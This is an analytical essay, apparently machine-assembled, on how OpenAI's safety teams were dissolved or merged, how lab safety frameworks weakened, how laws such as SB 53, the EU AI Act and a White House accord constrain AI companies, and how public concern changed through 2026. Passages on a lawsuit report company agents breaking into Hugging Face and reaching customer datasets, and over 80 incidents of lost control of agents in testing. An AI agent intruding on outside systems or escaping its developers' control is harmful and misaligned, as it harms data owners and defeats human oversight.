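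Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by August 2024. AGI means AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Kokotajlo was well informed because he had worked there, but he was hardly neutral, since he had quit because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, who led its safety work, left in November.

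### Two teams with a wider brief

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help both the company and society. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving. OpenAI dissolved the team. Brundage left on better terms than Leike. He expected to have more influence in the nonprofit sector, where he could publish more freely, and OpenAI offered to support his work.

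A month earlier, on 25 September, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. The team promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TechCrunch, quoted on Ftrain, described it as a team that explained the mission to the public and to the company's own employees. Despite the similar name, its job was different from Superalignment's, so its closure in early 2026 is weak evidence about technical safety work.

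OpenAI moved the mission alignment team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Panda (2026) reported in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that he said he would still help ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By the middle of August he had left the company. He had therefore carried on some of the team's work alone for about half a year, and it is unclear whether anyone continued it after he left.

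### The reorganisation of July 2026

Safety Systems is the part of OpenAI closest to its products. Johannes Heidecke took it over in 2024 and worked on model alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

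Chen said safety work should be part of developing new models, "with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Scandinaro's Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work on subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and Scandinaro moved to studying AI that improves itself.

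OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. In a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that different people are now in charge of different risks and that Scandinaro no longer runs a team responsible for all of them. They differ on whether this arrangement can still be called the Preparedness team.

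| OpenAI team | Start | End | Size | Where the work went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 25 at the end | Staff moved to other teams, mainly in research | Abolished |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | Unknown | No single successor known | Abolished |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | 7 at the end | Staff moved to other teams; the leader became chief futurist, then left | Abolished |
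| Preparedness | 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Unknown | Separate leaders for each risk, under the head of safety | Replaced |
| Safety Systems | By 2024 | Still exists | Unknown | Moved under the vice president of research and safety | Continued |

Superalignment's classification is the most debatable. OpenAI still had teams working on alignment in 2026, but none is known to have received Superalignment's four-year mandate or the computing power it was promised. Under a looser definition of a successor, Superalignment would be classified as "replaced" rather than "abolished".

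In Peters and Hogwood's study, federal organisations were replaced much more often than they were abolished, so OpenAI's record looks worse by comparison, but five teams at one company are too few for a firm conclusion. Closing a company team also has less effect than closing a federal office, since the same people may continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

All five teams belong to OpenAI, but this does not show that Google, Meta, Microsoft or Anthropic kept theirs intact. Changes at OpenAI are easier to see because it made an unusually specific promise about resources and its former employees have talked to journalists a great deal. A company can close a safety team it never announced without the public noticing.

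### What a merger keeps and what it removes

When a company merges a safety team into a larger group, the testers may keep their jobs, computers and projects, and may even become more effective. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that the people writing its assessments are not those closest to the models. A tester who works beside the engineers can find a problem while it is still easy to fix. Brockman made a similar argument for the changes at OpenAI, saying they would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

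Merging a safety team into the group that develops the model can make the team less independent, even if the testers and their tests stay the same. Suppose a tester finds a serious problem a week before a launch. In a separate team, the tester's manager has no product to deliver and can take the objection to the chief executive. After a merger, the objection may first reach a manager responsible for both the model's progress and its safety, who can settle the conflict without anyone outside the group hearing about it.

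A safety team can lose its work as well as its independence when it merges with another group. If the merged group sets its priorities by the next release, research that will only matter in several years has to compete with urgent fixes. Superalignment was especially vulnerable to this because it was preparing for systems that did not exist yet.

A separate team does not guarantee independence either. Superalignment had its own name, a co-founder as its leader and a public promise of resources, but these did not protect its budget, because the executives who funded it wanted the same chips for other purposes.

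Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's new structure can still stop a product. After the July merger, the company slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, when Jain explained the decision publicly. This counts against the view that the reorganisation silenced the safety staff. But OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, and it was then under heavy scrutiny because of the break-in. A launch with less public attention and no recent accident would be a harder test.

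The division of the Preparedness team raises a narrower problem. The Next Web argues that no single team now sees all the risks together. According to OpenAI, Jain does, but she also runs the rest of Safety Systems. This could matter most when risks combine, because someone needs time to notice that a model that is only moderately dangerous in cybersecurity and only moderately good at acting unsupervised might be very dangerous overall.

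### Resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after working for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so his departure did not shrink a safety team.

Coxon's argument went beyond broken promises. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

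Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was speaking for himself, and the percentage is a judgement that nobody can test. His description of Anthropic's research is better evidence, because he runs a large part of it and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it is.

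David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which became public in early October, bears more directly on the company's promises. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He did not think new rules and laws would be enough to fix this. He wanted the companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

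Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

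The reply does not really answer the objection, because improving safeguards after each failure is the method Robinson was criticising. OpenAI could have pointed out that it had just held back a model before release, which a company that learned only from accidents would not do. If Robinson is right that the problem is the culture, comparing policy documents would not reveal it. He wrote the reports that outsiders use to check the company's conduct, so he was in a good position to compare them with what he saw.

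Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to follow Robinson and Coxon in quitting, in an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether this is good advice depends a lot on who follows it and whether they leave together. A company that loses many experts at once may have to change its plans to keep the rest, but if they leave one at a time, it can replace each of them with someone less concerned about safety.

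### How much a departure proves

People often leave technology companies, and not only those who work on safety. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to The Next Web. They included the chief revenue officer, and at least one executive left because of illness. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Brockman was rebuilding the leadership before an expected IPO, and one source called the exits a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders.

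Axios also lists several safety-related departures in the same few weeks: Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. These departures would be more alarming if everyone else at the company had stayed. Tech Brew (2026) acknowledged in February that turnover at big technology firms is normal, but saw an ethical problem in so many prominent people leaving AI companies within a short time. That may be right, but a list of prominent departures can't establish it without figures for how many people stayed and how many joined.

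Public accounts of departures also overrepresent unhappy employees. Someone who leaves in anger is more likely to write an essay about it than someone who leaves for a better salary, and journalists look for former safety staff when a company is already in trouble.

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back a former employee's vested shares if that person criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose their shares, according to Kahn. After Vox revealed the terms that May, Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it and the company was changing its paperwork.

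The silence of people who left before then is weak evidence that they were content. Former employees had less to lose by speaking afterwards, so an increase in public criticism is also weak evidence that conditions got worse. Current employees face other limits. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, although Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation.

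A departure from one company may not be a loss for safety work as a whole. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic by the summer of 2026, and that Scandinaro had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. But only people who work at OpenAI can carry out its promises, and a researcher who joins a rival may have an interest in criticising their old employer.

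Departures are most valuable when they produce specific claims that others can check. Leike said his team lacked computing power, several other people independently described the same shortage, and The New Yorker later obtained an estimate. A general claim such as "The culture is broken" is harder to check, even from someone as well placed as Robinson.

### The missing figures

Headcounts and computing budgets would settle many of these arguments, but only some of these figures are public. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, and the Mission Alignment team had seven. Neither figure is a count of everyone at OpenAI who worked on severe risks. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half had left, but his estimate does not include how many replacements the company had hired.

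The most concrete recent figure is OpenAI's 20 percent estimate for the computing power its new monitoring requires. The 2023 pledge used the same percentage, but it was for the Superalignment team's research into controlling models that people could no longer supervise. Monitoring can catch a model that is misbehaving now, and a company could devote ample resources to it while giving that research almost nothing.

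A useful disclosure would state, using the same definitions every year, how many people work full time on severe risks and what share of the company's computing power their research gets. Neither number would help anyone build a dangerous model. Companies might object that safety is part of many engineers' jobs. That is true, particularly after a merger, but it also makes a shrinking safety effort easier to hide.

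OpenAI's safety promises have become less specific since 2023. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 only that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". OpenAI could keep that promise with very few staff and little computing power.

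## Laws, auditors and other outside constraints

By the end of 2026, California could fine the leading AI companies for breaking their own published rules, the European Commission could fine them for breaching the EU's AI Act, and six companies had promised President Trump that they would hire auditors. Most of these constraints make it hard for a company to have no safety framework, but do much less to stop it from weakening the one it has.

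In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies six tests to six ways of governing AI, including a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. It requires that outsiders can observe what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices did well on accountability because the Food and Drug Administration reviews a device before it goes on sale and can later withdraw its authorisation. Rost calls the AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one person's judgement, but Bovens's three conditions are a useful checklist.

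### How California's law works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

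The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. Each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, and the state can punish it for violating its framework.

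A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind gave no reasons when it removed numbers from its thresholds in September 2025, and this rule would probably have required some. But the law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and a company can delete even its most important promise as long as it publishes a reason afterwards.

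The law is stricter about late safety reports. A company must publish a report on a new model by the day of its release. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved, and a model card can serve this purpose. The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but not previews in general, so Google would find it harder to repeat its 2025 explanation for the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

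Some information goes only to the state. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot request these documents, but from 2027 it will get an annual report with anonymised totals.

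Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would embarrass it, but a company eager to release a profitable model could afford the fine.

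Whistleblower protections may matter more once journalists lose interest, because an attorney general can't punish a violation that nobody reports. Companies must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's response. They must not retaliate against these employees for reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A researcher in another part of the company, as Jacob Coxon was at Anthropic, might not qualify for these protections, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

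### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that both apply only to large frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

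The European Union's rules are tougher on paper. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which makes it more like the Food and Drug Administration than any American AI regulator is. By early December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

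The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that follow this chapter give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a safety report on each model. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, must not proceed if the risk is higher, and normally have to use independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but has to show that it complies in another way.

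The Code includes something like a pause commitment, and a regulator can ask questions about it. Each company still proposes its own limit on acceptable risk, so the commitment's effect depends heavily on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence to reject a bad limit.

### One document for the law, another for everything else

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI says the document is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and that it is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary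 document.

A company may reasonably want to keep its own safety policy separate from the document the law requires, so that the policy can use better definitions. California's definition of a catastrophe covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The legal duties also depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

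But the division leaves the most demanding promises in the voluntary document. The Frontier Governance Framework omits the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development of a Critical model. It says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. Its highest tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same test as the Critical threshold that Astra met, but the framework doesn't specify any safeguards for that tier.

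Anthropic deleted its general pause commitment about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. At most, the law required the company to publish its reasons, which it did anyway. SB 53 therefore sets a minimum, and companies can still weaken any voluntary commitment that goes beyond it. That minimum has some value because the companies it covers can no longer go back to publishing nothing, even if public attention fades.

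It is less certain that a company can choose which of its documents the law applies to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also seems to fit this definition, so an attorney general could argue that the company must comply with both documents. OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework and that the company has clearly named which document that is.

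The law also forbids materially misleading statements in any document about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company could break this rule by leaving a voluntary promise on its website while secretly ignoring it, but not by openly withdrawing the promise.

### Do penalties make policies vaguer?

SB 53's fines give companies a reason to write vague safety frameworks. A company that promises to run a test every three months violates its framework if a test is late, but it could hardly violate a promise to test "as appropriate."

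Many phrases in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leave the company discretion. OpenAI will estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Most of its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory", and it has not yet written any for manipulation. This wording would help OpenAI answer the Midas Project's complaint that it published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

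Some of this vagueness is justified, because nobody has a good way to measure in advance how well a model could manipulate an election, and a made-up number would be worse than none. OpenAI also describes its tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons in reasonable detail.

The dates only partly support the legal explanation. xAI weakened its wording in August 2025 and Google DeepMind did so in September, both before Newsom signed SB 53, although the bill was already in the legislature. xAI's removal of its two numerical limits in June 2026 fits the explanation better because the law was then in force, but the company was also rewriting its framework to match the EU's vocabulary. The law's penalties probably add to an existing tendency to weaken commitments.

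Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring more specific content, such as a named test for each threshold and the result that would trigger safeguards. A vague framework would then violate the law. SB 53 already penalises companies that fail to publish a compliantframework, so a company that left out thresholds altogether would risk a penalty, but the law does little against a framework that covers every required subject in general terms.

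### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit relies on laws much older than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its rules on public nuisance. Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53, possibly because the break-in fits that law's definition of a critical safety incident poorly. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, while Hugging Face reported that the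 agents had accessed five customer datasets. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. It also seeks restitution, the profits from the alleged practices, and orders that would force OpenAI to change how it operates. An order to change its testing could cost OpenAI far more than the largest fine under SB 53, particularly if it delayed new models.

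According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office issued a subpoena on 30 September, which journalists and nonprofits can't do.

OpenAI replied that every major AI company has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single OpenAI out. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. The first part has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. But it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safety practices.

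The court has not yet ruled on any of this. If California wins, breaking a public safety promise will become riskier even where no AI law covers it. That would give companies another reason to promise less. Under consumer protection law alone, companies might be safest saying nothing, but SB 53 rules that out by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

State attorneys general also have a less noticed source of power over OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that they secured commitments about safety decisions when OpenAI restructured. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, these commitments were made to officials who can go to court. The group also notes that the nonprofit kept full control over safety decisions, and argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how staff tested an unreleased model, whether they supervised it and how soon they resumed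 work.

### The White House Accord

The newest constraint is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

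Under the Accord, each company should have four layers of protection. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The 2023 commitments had no such checks, so the Accord improves on them in this respect.

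The Accord had no dates at first. The White House published dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
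| Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to check some things quickly, such as whether a company has announced a plan. The auditors' work is more important. Companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking whether a company follows rules it has just written for itself.

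Outside auditors certified management practices under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, but this had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. The Accord's auditors are likewise supposed to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". They would be more useful if they tested the models and tried to defeat the safeguards themselves.

The companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors. In a Fortune opinion piece, *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, although Schellman sells this kind of service and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work.

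No public body can penalise a company for missing these dates, so the Accord relies on companies' fear of embarrassment and on the White House's continued interest. That interest has changed quickly before. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described the government's new testing agreements in May as a sharp change from its earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them at the signing of the Accord.

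Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories of the accord as saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Outside assessors and Anthropic's Trust

Some companies already let outsiders examine their models. An assessor who works closely with a company's staff can see evidence that is not in its model cards. METR's reviewers, for example, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support one of its main claims.

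The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between checking a company's own assessment and testing the model with independent methods. Checking the assessment can reveal careless reasoning, but only independent testing is likely to reveal a danger that the company's tests weren't designed to find. The Forum says that developers "may" use outside assessors, with the timing and depth most likely to give meaningful results. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use third parties and to report the extent of their involvement, so a company could comply by reporting that no third party had tested its model.

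Assessors also depend on the company for access. OpenAI says that outside testing keeps it from merely confirming its own views, and that testers work under confidentiality and publication terms. Such terms are reasonable when a test could reveal how to make a weapon, but they also limit what the public learns, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's reviewers had found most informative. Even an assessor embedded in the company, with full access to its training runs, could not delay a release unless the company had agreed beforehand to allow it.

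Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than an auditor. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, they would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of the board. They could then replace directors who ignored safety. The company's policy also lets the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and requires the Trust's approval if Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify its own.

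The Trust can work without press attention, but only if its trustees are willing to confront the company. They had not demanded a review by the time of the August report. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which could matter more after Anthropic's planned share sale.

### Which constraints need an audience

| Constraint | Who can act | On what evidence | Cost to the company | If attention fades |
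|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Public reports, confidential filings, whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | Duties continue; lawsuits become less likely |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general | Published framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code | European Commission | Frameworks and model reports sent to the AI Office | Up to 3 percent of turnover; possible withdrawal of a model | Duties continue, with permanent staff |
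| California's general laws | Attorney general | Subpoenaed documents | $2,500 per violation, profits, court orders | A case continues once it has begun |
| White House Accord | The company's own board | Auditors' reports | Embarrassment | Probably weakens quickly |
| Outside assessors | Assessors can only advise or publish | Whatever the company shares | A critical report | The company can reduce access |
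| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Risk Reports and other company information | An outside review; eventually new directors | Little direct effect |

The routine duties should best survive a loss of public attention. A company that releases a model when few people are paying attention must still publish its report under SB 53, and a missing report is easy to notice. Proving that a company misjudged a threshold is much harder, and an elected attorney general has little reason to spend money on such a case when voters don't care. Bonta's suit came four months after a famous accident, so it doesn't show that California would act without one.

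The laws can also change. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But the act does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress made the Accord law and overrode the state laws at the same time, the companies would be legally required to hire auditors but might no longer have to follow their own published frameworks.

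## Did the weakening follow a fall in public attention?

Americans became less worried about extinction from AI between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, but most of that worry had returned by June 2025. Four of the six clearest weakenings of company safety frameworks came between May 2025 and February 2026, when worry had largely recovered. Politicians' interest in severe risks stayed low for longer, and the weakenings match that period much better. But a new American government took office in the same period, and models were getting close to the companies' thresholds, so timing alone cannot show what caused the changes.

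### Concern about extinction

Most of the evidence is about public concern, which is not quite the same as attention, since someone can tell a pollster that extinction worries them and then not think about it for a year. Even the evidence on concern is thin. Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run polls about AI are rare.

The best series on severe risk comes from the pollster YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). The lowest reading came in late 2024 (MarketingProfs), and concern later recovered (YouGov, 2025). The last three rows of the table are harder to compare with the rest.

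| Date | What the poll asked about | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI ending the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | The same | 36% |
| March 2025 | The same | 37% |
| June 2025 | The same | 43% |
| Early 2026 | "A technology" ending the human race | 41% |
| September 2026 | AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
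| September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% |

Concern fell by ten points in about twenty months, then rose by seven points in about seven months. The polls in late 2024 and June 2025 each had around 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly four points. The fall and the recovery are therefore probably real, but the difference between 36 and 37 percent is too small to be meaningful. The second and third readings were a year apart, so most of the fall could have come early or late in 2024.

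It is harder to say how far concern rose in 2026. In early 2026 YouGov asked about technology in general. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals since 2023 but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44 percent. If concern among moderates was somewhere in between, about half of Americans were concerned, a little more than in April 2023.

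Other polls that month found higher numbers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports one of them, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the source of the 73 percent in the table. Comparing 73 percent with the 46 percent of 2023 would exaggerate the increase, because it is easier to agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival than to worry that it will end the human race.

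### General unease and low priority

Polls about AI in general show a different pattern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every later survey up to June 2026, so this measure shows no clear fall in concern.

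Answers to a broader YouGov question followed a different pattern. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in the spring of 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Much of this unease is about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. People who worry about their jobs may want AI regulated, but they have no particular reason to care whether a company keeps its rule on bioweapons.

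Most voters who expect AI to cause human extinction still don't name it as one of their top two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

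The figure is even lower on Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, which Peters and Hogwood used to date the peaks of public concern. Gallup (2026) has no separate category for AI. The closest one, advances in computers and technology, got less than half a percent in most months from January to July 2026 and 1 percent in April. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows it at 1 percent or less through September, after a summer of AI accidents. By this measure, AI never became a leading public concern in 2026, and a company deciding whether to drop a promise had little reason to fear voters.

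### Newspapers, searches and summits

News coverage of AI became more alarmed in 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to compare the language of articles before and after ChatGPT's release. Warnings became much more common, and articles more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. The study ends too early to show whether this language later became less common.

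Google searches for existential risk from AI rose in the spring of 2023 and fell back within months. Search data is a poor basis for a longer timeline, though, because interest in the terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped suddenly on 5 June 2025 and dropped as suddenly at the start of August, and no known event explains either change.

Politicians' interest is easier to follow. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. According to AlgorithmWatch's critical essay *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, she went on to praise the American companies' voluntary rules and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

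The international summits dropped "safety" from their names too. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Names are a crude measure, and the Seoul summit produced the strongest promise of all without "safety" in its title. But together with the American vice president's speech in Paris, the new names suggest that governments were less interested in severe risks by early 2025, when public concern was only just starting to recover.

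### The surge of 2026

Attention to AI grew for several reasons in 2026, only some of them related to severe risks. Fortune (2026) reports that three separate polling efforts found majorities turning against data centres in February and March. Many people were worried about electricity prices, which are unrelated to severe risks such as a model escaping human control.

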